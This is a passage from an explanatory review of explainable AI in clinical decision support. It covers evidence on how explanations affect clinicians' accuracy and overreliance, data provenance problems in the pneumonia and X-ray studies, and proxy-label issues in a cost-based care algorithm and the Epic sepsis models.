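Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled results from 27 articles, not all of them medical. People given AI support with explanations did better than people with no help. In a comparison with 7,706 participants, explanations added only a small gain over AI support alone. Studies at higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true effect may be smaller.

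Haag also found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples. Ud Din and colleagues, however, think examples and counterfactuals help more than heat maps because they make doctors compare alternatives. Their strongest evidence is a randomised study of 118 people, in which counterfactuals beat LIME and another attribution method on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not experts, so the study is weak evidence about doctors.

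### Where the outcomes diverge

"Does it work for the user?" can refer to several outcomes, and the answer differs between them. Ud Din and colleagues counted the studies that measured each outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Better with explanations | Mixed | No effect or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 2 |
| Decisions or diagnostic accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 5 |
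| Usefulness for clinical action | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The accuracy row is too favourable to explanations because some studies compared AI plus explanation with no AI at all. The review cites the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive result, although nearly all of the gain came from the AI's prediction rather than the explanation. The usefulness figures are largely based on clinicians' opinions of the explanations. For Ehsan and Riedl, an actionable explanation increases what a user can do, which is harder to show with a rating scale.

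Understanding is also difficult to measure by asking users. In another of the more rigorous studies, 27 ophthalmologists looked at six types of AI output and often overestimated how well they understood them. This matters for causability, whose definition combines understanding with satisfaction, because a doctor can be satisfied with an explanation that she has misread.

Highly rated explanations may not affect practice either. In a survey of 97 clinicians, Grad-CAM heat maps scored well for understanding and trust. When researchers added such heat maps to the routine work of 45 emergency physicians reading chest X-rays for covid-19, the physicians did not change their diagnoses. The two studies involved different people and tasks, so the comparison is imperfect, but a hospital relying on the survey alone would have had the wrong idea of what to expect. Diagnosis did improve significantly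 in a different deployment across three centres.

More explanation does not reliably produce more understanding. Researchers gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed support for diagnosing breast cancer, from a confidence score up to a map of the tumour with further confidence information. The extra detail made the output harder to understand and lowered diagnostic accuracy. Trust stayed about the same, so measuring trust alone would not have revealed either problem.

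### When the advice is wrong

Overreliance, which many researchers call automation bias, means following a system's advice when it is wrong. Clinicians themselves worry about this. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of the 22 health professionals interviewed raised the danger of errors that an AI system states with confidence. A consultant surgeon observed that a junior doctor's mistake usually shows, for instance in a hesitant voice, but that a junior may feel unable to question an AI system that sounds confident.

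Explanations could expose bad reasoning, or they could make bad advice more convincing. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), clinical research shows that almost all types of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but don't necessarily help them tell good advice from bad.

An invented example shows why this can look like success. Suppose a doctor and a model disagree about 100 patients, and the model is right about 80 of them. If the doctor follows the model half the time, regardless of who is right, she ends up right about 50 patients (40 by following the model and 10 by ignoring it). If an explanation persuades her to follow it 70% of the time, still regardless of who is right, she ends up right about 62 (56 and 6). She is no better at telling when to trust the model, and she now follows 14 wrong recommendations instead of 10. If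 the model were right about only 30 of the 100, the same explanation would reduce the number she gets right from 50 to 42.

Persuasive explanations will therefore tend to look good in trials of good models and bad in trials of poor ones. This may explain some of the mixed results Jackson and colleagues found, but it does not explain the respiratory failure trial, where heat maps helped slightly with both kinds of model.

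Few studies have tested overreliance directly, and most of the results are discouraging. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of ten clinicians in which 86% complied with the AI even on cases that the researchers had deliberately misclassified. They also cite an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, in which heat maps did not reduce overreliance, with or without added numerical information. The review left this experiment out of its main count because the explanations were hand-made. In an eye-tracking study, physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the advice was unsafe.

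However, Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which explanations of incorrect advice lowered clinicians' trust, as a good explanation should. Two designs that force doctors to deliberate have also shown promise. One presents evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other shows similar past cases instead of a heat map. The tests involved only ten and sixteen clinicians, so it is too early to rely on either design.

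### Timing, workload and alerts

Explanations take time to read, and hospital staff often have little. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which time limits made doctors' unaided diagnoses worse. When the hurried doctors had AI, they relied on it and did as well as colleagues without a limit, which helps if the advice is right. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, overreliance and similar biases appeared particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. An explanation that doctors use well in a quiet laboratory may do harm on a busy ward. Only two of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review took place in real clinical settings.

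The timing and wording of advice matter too, although the evidence is thin. Cabitza and colleagues found that doctors performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment, even though an early recommendation could anchor their thinking. Adam and colleagues found that people agreed with an AI system more often when its advice was worded as an instruction than when it gave similar information neutrally. Neither change alters the model or the reasons for its advice, so a study of explanations has to hold timing and wording constant.

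The Australian clinicians cared about the timing of alerts and the number of false alarms at least as much as the reasons for the alerts. An alert that comes too early or too late can make staff anxious, and too many false alarms lead to alarm fatigue, where people stop responding. One nurse suggested placing the prediction over the chart of observations so that staff could read them together, then wondered whether anyone would want the explanation at all. Following all of this advice could make an alert much better without making the model any easier to understand.

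### Doctors, nurses and patients

If explanation is a relationship, results for one group of users may not hold for another. The clearest differences so far are between experienced and inexperienced clinicians. Gaube and colleagues found that less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, while experts did not benefit significantly. Jackson and colleagues report two studies in which experts were less likely than others to follow incorrect advice. Junior doctors may therefore benefit most from explanations but also be the most easily misled by incorrect advice.

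Much less is known about nurses, and most claims about what "clinicians" do with explanations are really about doctors. Only three of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed recruited nurses. The Australian researchers interviewed equal numbers of doctors and nurses, but they report differences by experience and not by profession. Nurses often see an alert first and decide whether to call a doctor, so an explanation that helps with diagnosis may not be the one they need.

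Patients appear to be more vulnerable than experienced physicians to wrong AI advice. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, lay people shown explanations followed wrong advice more readily, while experienced physicians resisted it better. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* quotes Xu's conclusion that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". The finding may depend on the task. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, lay people read radiology reports, and some corrected their own wrong answers after seeing an explanation for a wrong AI prediction, apparently because the poor reasoning in the explanation made them reconsider their own.

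Patients also use explanations for different purposes. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the same skin experiments, suggests that AI should help people arrive at an appointment with observations, uncertainties and questions. An explanation could do that well without improving the patient's diagnostic accuracy, the outcome most experiments measure.

### Part of explainability or a test of it?

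The evidence supports including one part of user experience in explainability, namely whether the intended users correctly understand what they are told. If a doctor cannot tell from a heat map what the model relied on, the map has not explained the prediction to her. Chen and colleagues are right that examining the model alone cannot establish whether users have understood.

Users' satisfaction and trust can both rise while accuracy stays the same, and trust can rise when the advice is wrong. If satisfaction and trust counted towards explainability, developers could make a system more explainable by making its explanations more persuasive, including explanations of its mistakes. Accuracy and overreliance matter more to patients, but they also depend on the quality of the model, the doctor's skill and the time available, and a system should not count as less explainable because the emergency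 department is busy.

These outcomes are better treated as separate tests of whether an explanation helps. Holzinger and colleagues' distinction between explainability and causability would come close to this if causability did not include satisfaction. Social transparency is a kind of information given to doctors rather than an outcome, because a doctor can be told why a colleague ignored a score, much as they can be told about the training data.

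Developers can also better identify what to fix if they distinguish understanding from its effects. If the clinicians in the respiratory failure trial could not see that the model was relying on bone density, they needed a clearer explanation. If they saw it and followed the advice anyway, a clearer heat map would not have helped, and the remedy is training, changing how the system presents its advice, or withdrawing the model.

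## Why explain where the data came from and how they were combined?

A doctor can read a chart correctly and still be misled if she misunderstands the records behind the model. Mesinovic and colleagues argue that clinicians who understand how developers collected and integrated the data can spot bias in a system and allow for it. This requires a record of where the data came from, whom they describe and how they were changed (data provenance), and an account of how data from different sources, formats and times were combined into the model's input (data integration). Two well-known pneumonia studies show how much of this a doctor or developer could learn from the model's explanation alone.

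### From the bedside to the model

Suppose a nurse draws blood from the invented intensive care patient. *MLHOps* (Khattak, Subasri and colleagues, 2023), a guide to running machine learning in hospitals, describes the kinds of steps the lactate result goes through before it can add 0.12 to a risk score. A feature attribution is calculated from the finished table after the last step, without checking whether the values are correct.

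Hospital staff record data to treat patients and to get paid, not to train models. Khattak and colleagues list billing data and insurance claims among the possible sources. A diagnosis entered for billing may reflect what the hospital could charge for, but on a chart it looks the same as one a doctor confirmed. Devices also make errors. In *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) note that pulse oximeters overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin. A chart could show a reassuring oxygen level reducing such a patient's predicted risk, with no sign that the true level was lower.

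Hospitals also name and measure things differently, so developers map local terms onto a shared vocabulary, often by hand. If one hospital reports lactate in millimoles per litre and another in milligrams per decilitre, the second hospital's numbers are about nine times as large. If nobody converts them, its healthy patients will look severely ill. An explanation that cites lactate would then correctly show what drove the model's prediction but make no medical sense. Someone also has to decide which hospital admissions and death register entries belong to the same person, and if they miss a match, a patient who died can be recorded as having survived.

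Most models need one value per period, so developers might use the highest lactate from the first 24 hours. A doctor who consults the model two hours after admission may have only one reading. That reading still appears on the chart as "highest lactate", although in training the label meant the highest value over 24 hours. If nobody has measured lactate, the software may fill in a typical value (imputation). A normal lactate can then appear on the chart as a reason for low risk even though no test took place.

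Finally, developers choose which patients to include. Alderman and colleagues point out that sampling from large urban hospitals can leave out people in remote areas. If the mortality model's developers had excluded everyone who stayed less than a day, the model would have learned nothing from patients who died within hours, yet a chart for such a patient would look as complete as any other.

Some of these errors leave signs in an explanation, such as a feature that changes the predicted risk in an unexpected direction. The pneumonia studies show what people can and cannot infer from these signs.

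### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die. Hospitals could then admit the patients at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe what happened. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

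A less accurate system learned readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But using the rule to decide admissions would have been dangerous, because asthmatic patients are at much higher risk if they are not in hospital.

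The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct this, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. They chose logistic regression, in which anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

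Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. They trained a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features. People can inspect every curve, and the model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843). Asthma again lowered the risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but wanted further investigation before editing the model. (Some later accounts present the explanation for lung disease as established, which goes further than the original evidence.)

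The curve for heart rate exposed another flaw in the data. The heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of patients, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered zero whenever the rate was normal or they had not measured it. A doctor reading one patient's chart would notice that the zero was wrong, but she could not tell from the chart what it stood for. The flaw is hard to repair because the data contain no rates in the normal range from which to learn the risk.

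In both instances, the model's explanation showed something odd, and people had to know about the data to find out what it was. An odd pattern is not always a mistake. In the same model, the risk of death jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may change people's insurance and access to care, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, but they also say the second jump could be an artefact. Studying the curve more closely would not settle which explanation is right.

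Knowledge of the data might not have been enough by itself either. Many clinicians would have known that asthmatic patients go to intensive care, but they had no reason to mention it to the developers until they saw the rule. Caruana (2017) argued in a later talk that most data contain "unexpected landmines" and are much too difficult to understand fully, so developers should make the model as intelligible as possible. The asthma case therefore supports interpretability as much as it supports explaining the data.

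### X-rays that gave away their hospital

Odd patterns are harder to notice in images than in tables, because an image has no column labelled "asthma". In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept X-rays from Indiana for testing. The three sources together provided 158,323 images. A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

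The two sources had very different rates of pneumonia, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH. Simply ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, regardless of what the images showed, gave an AUC of 0.861. When the researchers tested the network on each source separately, its AUC was only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. Much of its AUC of 0.931 on the combined images therefore came from telling the two sources apart. They were easy to distinguish, as another network trained only to identify the hospital system was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each.

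To check that the mixture was responsible, Zech and colleagues built training sets that all had a 5% rate of pneumonia overall but divided the cases differently between the two sources.

| Pneumonia rate in training | AUC on new images from the same sources | AUC on Indiana images |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

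The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on familiar hospitals and the worse it tended to do elsewhere. This is strong evidence that the way developers combine data can create a shortcut. The Indiana figures are less certain because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia. The original network, trained on pooled data, still scored higher in Indiana than networks trained on Mount Sinai alone (0.756) or NIH alone (0.725). The main harm was that anyone who saw only the 0.931 would have greatly overestimated the network's performance elsewhere.

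Zech and colleagues' heat maps for the network that identified hospitals highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray to mark left or right. If a pneumonia network's heat map highlighted the token, a radiologist would have good reason to distrust the result. But hiding the tokens would not have removed the shortcut. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. A heat map centred on the lungs could therefore look medically sensible even when the network was responding to how a scanner or software had processed the image.

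One network could separate Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without error. The researchers learned only by looking through the images by hand that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common among inpatients than emergency patients (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a model built for one hospital could use differences between the scanners to predict pneumonia.

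The X-rays from Mount Sinai were also labelled by a looser standard than those from the other two sources. The labelling software counted a Mount Sinai X-ray as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. A heat map could not have shown this difference, because the labelling rule is not in the image.

A similar problem appeared during the pandemic in *Evaluation of deep learning for COVID‐19 diagnosis*, where the covid-19 X-rays came from one database and the normal X-rays from others. When the researchers tested one network on normal images from a database it had not been trained on, it put nearly every image in the same class (sensitivity 0.96, specificity 0.00), as would be expected if it had learned to recognise the databases instead of the disease.

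External validation, or testing a model on patients from places or periods it was not built on, can catch such failures without anyone explaining the data. But it can miss flaws that are the same everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network may learn to detect the tube, pass its tests at other hospitals, and then miss the untreated patients who need the diagnosis most. External validation might also miss the asthma pattern if other hospitals send asthmatic patients to intensive care.

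### Datasheets, model cards and STANDING Together

Someone has to record these facts before anyone can explain them. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) propose that every dataset come with a datasheet covering why its creators made it, what it contains, how they collected it and what it is suitable for. They base the idea on the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet describing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), the datasheet questions for a dataset include who funded it, whether it is a sample of a larger set, and whether the data came from the people described or from third parties.

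*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using datasheets to record how a dataset's creators handled missing values and what the filled-in values mean, so that the next user does not have to work it out. One line in a datasheet would have explained the zero heart rates. Model cards serve the same purpose for trained models.

Alderman and colleagues present a medical version, the STANDING Together recommendations, with contributions from more than 350 people in 58 countries. Of the 29 recommendations, 18 are for people who document health datasets and 11 are for people who use them. The documentation should include the original setting of the data, how the creators sampled and combined sources, which values they changed, how much data is missing and why, and how medical practice or equipment changed over time. It should also note if any of this information is unavailable.

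Following these recommendations would probably have exposed most of the problems with the X-rays, since they cover devices, the selection of sources and differences in how data were acquired. They would have been less certain to expose the asthma problem. Under the recommendations, the creators should list known or expected sources of bias, but they would first have had to realise that good care for asthmatic patients was one. The recommendations also rest on expert consensus, which is good evidence of what specialists think is worth recording, but not of whether recording it makes models safer.

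Current practice falls far short of this standard. In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence Model Documentation in Translational Science*, Brereton, Malik and colleagues (2023) found no agreed best practice for documenting medical models and described the existing frameworks as fragmented. Alderman and colleagues report that health datasets often record demographic details too poorly to show which groups they represent. Developers who use such a dataset cannot disclose which groups it represents, even if they want to.

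### Showing users the training data

Gebru and colleagues designed datasheets mainly for people who build systems. Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, adapted them for people who use systems or are affected by them. Their explanations answer short questions about how the developers collected the data, the demographics of the people in them, recommended uses, known problems and general facts. After a first study with 17 people, Anik and Bunt dropped the questions about who created, funded and maintained the dataset, because participants understood the answers but did not find them useful.

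In the second study, 27 people looked at explanations for four imaginary systems, which made bail recommendations, read facial expressions, assessed university applications and recognised speakers. The explanations for two of the systems revealed obvious warning signs, such as a small sample or an unbalanced mix of people. Median trust was 26.5 for these systems and 31 for the other two, on a scale from 6 to 42. Machine learning experts and beginners did not differ significantly. Two-thirds of the participants found the demographic information the most influential part.

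Participants trusted the system less when the data looked bad, which is encouraging because many explanations of individual predictions raise trust whether or not the system deserves it. However, five of the 27 participants said that the mere presence of an explanation made them trust a system more. The study had no comparison group without explanations and no medical scenario, and it measured opinions, not decisions. The warning signs were also much easier to see than those in the pneumonia data, where a bar chart of patients by age and sex would not have led anyone to suspect the asthma rule.

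One of the two machine learning experts in the first study worried that the public would misunderstand some of the details, and that a list of known problems would provoke complaints about fair systems. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Negative Consequences of Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2023) accept that explaining training data can do harm as well as good and propose studying how to prevent the harm.

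### Documentation or explanation?

Many researchers would agree that doctors need information about the data but would call it documentation rather than explanation. Barbosa and colleagues, for example, use "transparency" for how clear, reproducible and justified a process is, and "explainability" only for methods that give physicians understandable explanations. A datasheet is also the same for every patient, so it can't by itself explain an individual patient's score.

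Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues reply that explanations of the data's origin and type are "almost always essential" to understanding how an algorithm works. In the asthma case, they argue, a correct account of the mathematics would not give a doctor the reason for the prediction, which was how hospitals had treated the patients in the training data. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) goes further. It builds on datasheets and model cards to propose explanations of the whole process that led to a system, so that people can challenge its decisions.

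The reply works for only some facts about the data. "Asthma lowers this patient's score because asthmatic patients in the training data went straight to intensive care" answers a question about why the model made a prediction, and it would be odd to deny that it is an explanation. The name of the dataset's funder usually doesn't answer such a question. A reasonable test is whether the prediction, or how far a doctor should rely on it, would change if the fact were different. The labelling rule at Mount Sinai and the meaning of a zero heart rate both pass this test. Much of a typical datasheet does not, and is better described as documentation that someone can use to build an explanation.

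Developers can sometimes measure whether a data choice matters. *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2020) says that the explainability of data collection and preparation gets too little attention compared with that of algorithms, and it describes a method that trains one model on the raw data and another on the processed data, then compares their outputs. If filling in missing lactate values raises a patient's predicted risk from 0.15 to 0.24, the doctor should know. If it changes no patient's predicted risk, it can stay in the datasheet. This comparison would not have uncovered the asthma problem, which was already in the raw data. Once someone has found a problem like that, a one-line note beside the chart is enough to tell the doctor that asthmatic patients in these data usually went straight to intensive care.

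## Why explain the choice of problem?

A doctor who knows where a model's data came from may still misunderstand what the model predicts, because someone had to turn a broad aim, such as finding the patients who need most help, into a quantity that software can predict from records. Mesinovic and colleagues count this step as part of explainability but say little about why. Two examples provide better reasons. A US care programme looked for the sickest patients by predicting their costs, and a sepsis alarm's measured accuracy depends on what counts as sepsis and how soon it has to happen.

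### Six choices behind one score

Defining a problem for a clinical model involves at least six choices. For the invented intensive care patient with a predicted risk of 0.24, they might be:

- the target outcome, which is what the doctors care about (whether the patient survives the illness)
- the recorded label, which is the entry in the records that stands for that outcome ("died in hospital")
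- the population (adults who stay in intensive care for at least a day)
- the moment of prediction (24 hours after admission)
- the horizon, or how far ahead the prediction reaches (the end of the hospital stay)
- the decision that the score should inform (whether to call a senior doctor)

A proxy label is a label that differs from the outcome that matters. Death in hospital is a fairly close proxy for death from the illness, but others are much looser.

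Changing any of the first five choices could change the 0.24. Using the number for a different decision would not change it, but might make it useless. For example, if the hospital wants to know who would benefit from more aggressive treatment, a high risk of death is a poor guide, because some of the patients at highest risk are beyond help.

Developers make all of these choices before anyone can calculate a feature attribution. The chart for lactate, age and blood pressure would be just as faithful to the model if they had chosen badly. Accuracy tests may not reveal a bad label either. Passi and Barocas (2019) point out in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* that the test data usually get their labels the same way as the training data, so the results show how well a model predicts the label rather than the true outcome.

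### A programme that ranked patients by cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. In the health system studied, patients with scores above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the programme. The primary care doctor of anyone above the 55th percentile received some background information and a prompt to consider enrolment.

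The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients, using records from 2013 to 2015. They had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health, a combination that outsiders rarely get. At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

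The algorithm did not use race. It used one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including difficulties with transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Because the algorithm predicted cost rather than illness, it gave Black patients lower scores, on average, than equally ill White patients.

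To test the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only what each model predicted. They then looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
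| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, while that group's share of costs fell by about a quarter. In a separate simulation with the original algorithm, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures the size of the gap, which no model in the table came close to closing. News reports could easily mistake the increase for the benefit of a better label.

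The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost. With the same inputs and training process, the new label reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

This could happen without anyone being careless. One aim of these programmes is to save money, and the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

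### Two equally ill patients

In an invented example, Anna and Beth each have four chronic conditions of the same severity. Anna's care cost $10,000 last year. Beth's cost $6,000, because she lives far from a clinic and missed several appointments. A simple model predicts next year's cost:

predicted cost = 0.8 × last year's cost + $500 × number of chronic conditions

The model predicts $10,000 for Anna (8,000 + 2,000) and $6,800 for Beth (4,800 + 2,000). If the programme accepts everyone above $8,000, Anna gets a nurse and Beth does not.

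Suppose the average patient has two conditions and cost $5,000 last year, which gives a baseline of $5,000. The SHAP attributions are then:

Anna: 5,000 + 4,000 (past cost) + 1,000 (conditions) = 10,000

Beth: 5,000 + 800 (past cost) + 1,000 (conditions) = 6,800

Both charts correctly show that past cost accounts for the whole difference between the two women. The predictions may well come true too, since Beth will probably still have trouble getting to a clinic next year.

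A doctor reading the charts may see what is wrong if the screen labels the output "predicted cost", but may conclude that Anna is sicker if the label is "risk score". With either label, the doctor might wonder why spending is a reason for needing care, just as the asthma rule made researchers wonder about pneumonia. But developers could easily remove that clue by leaving past cost out of the inputs. The model would still predict cost, relying more on appointments and procedures, which are also fewer for someone who cannot reach a clinic.

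A model that predicted illness would give Anna and Beth the same score only if their records were equally complete. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions, so even the better label can have a weaker form of the same bias.

### Which sepsis, and how soon?

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that warns staff about patients at risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. They measured an AUC of 0.63, while Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

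Much of the dispute was about the label. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but he objects to Epic defining sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considers imprecise and not meaningful to hospitals or patients.

Timing was a problem as well. The model used antibiotics as an input, and doctors order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis. A feature attribution could correctly show that antibiotics contributed to a high score, but the doctor who ordered them would learn nothing from the alert. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Kamran and colleagues in which the model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than guessing, when only predictions made before treatment counted.

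The model also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies, with a total cohort of 922,754, and found an AUC of 0.65.

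In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can tune to their own records. It uses a clinical label called Sepsis-3, based on signs of infection and organ failure. Dutta and colleagues ran it silently on 198,494 hospital visits and compared its scores with three common definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | Median time from arrival to onset | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
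| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 4.1 hours | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 5.8 hours | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 1.7 hours | 0.85 |

The model and the patients were the same in every row. An attribution for any one score would also be the same, even though a patient might have sepsis under one definition but not another.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. These figures count each encounter once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues tested whether each score predicted sepsis within the next four hours, the AUC was 0.75 to 0.86. Staff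 would have to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one case that develops within four hours, compared with four to eight to find one at any point in the stay. A nurse drawing up a watch list could use the longer horizon, but a doctor deciding whether to give antibiotics immediately needs the shorter one. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that most studies of such models do not examine performance comprehensively, and that many judge them only patient by patient.

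The new version seems to depend much less on what doctors have already done. Its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when Wong and colleagues measured it against the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUC under Sepsis-3 when they used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures. But the AUC fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order, so some of the dependence may remain.

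The model also cannot give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. For this reason, Wong and colleagues excluded between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. A doctor who doesn't know about this limitation could take the lack of an alert as reassurance.

An Epic spokesperson told the healthcare journalist Anuja Vaidya that the studies in the meta-analysis mostly tested first-generation models, and that researchers had since validated the current one. That is a fair defence of the new version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025, according to Epic's own figures, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new one. Neither of the 2026 studies tested whether the new version saves lives.

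### How the problem changes during a project

Published papers usually present the problem as if the developers had known it from the start. Passi and Barocas saw a less orderly process during six months with the data science team of a large US company, where one of them worked as a data scientist. The project they describe was for a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which collects the details of people with poor credit who want a car loan and sells these "leads" to dealers. Its managers wanted better leads.

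The team first had to decide what "better" meant, and agreed that a good lead was someone to whom a particular dealer would lend. But few dealers shared their decisions, so the team could not predict them. It turned to credit scores, which CarCorp had for only about 10% of leads, and then only as ranges that did not line up with one another. A business analyst's rule of thumb was that people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the team tried to predict who was above 500. Many people scored between 476 and 525, where the best model did little better than chance, and the company halted the project.

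Passi and Barocas call the result a "chain" of proxies, in which a credit score stood for a dealer's decision, which stood for the chance of a loan, which stood for quality. Each change affected the people in the data. Matching people to dealers would have given almost everyone some chance of a loan, but also repeated any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. A credit score cut-off of 500 might have introduced dealers to people they would normally ignore, but it would have shut out everyone below it. The team never discussed these effects and chose on the basis of cost and the available data.

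Although this was a single project at one company outside medicine, hospital data create similar pressures. Costs are easy to find in insurance claims and illness is hard to measure, so a team that wanted to predict need could end up predicting cost. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* also shows why a final report may not reveal the change. When the CarCorp analyst explained why the project had failed, he cited the difficulty of separating people just above 500 from those just below, not the quality of leads. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) calls for protocols to test whether a target variable is valid. Developers would need to repeat such a test each time the target changes, because the label they test in the first month may not be the one they use in the sixth.

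### Starting from the clinical decision

Combi and colleagues want developers to study the clinical decision before building anything. They recommend CRISP-DM (the Cross Industry Standard Process for Data Mining), which divides a project into six phases: business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment. They think textbooks now cover preparation, modelling and evaluation well but often neglect the other three, in which developers learn what the system is for and what its users will need explained.

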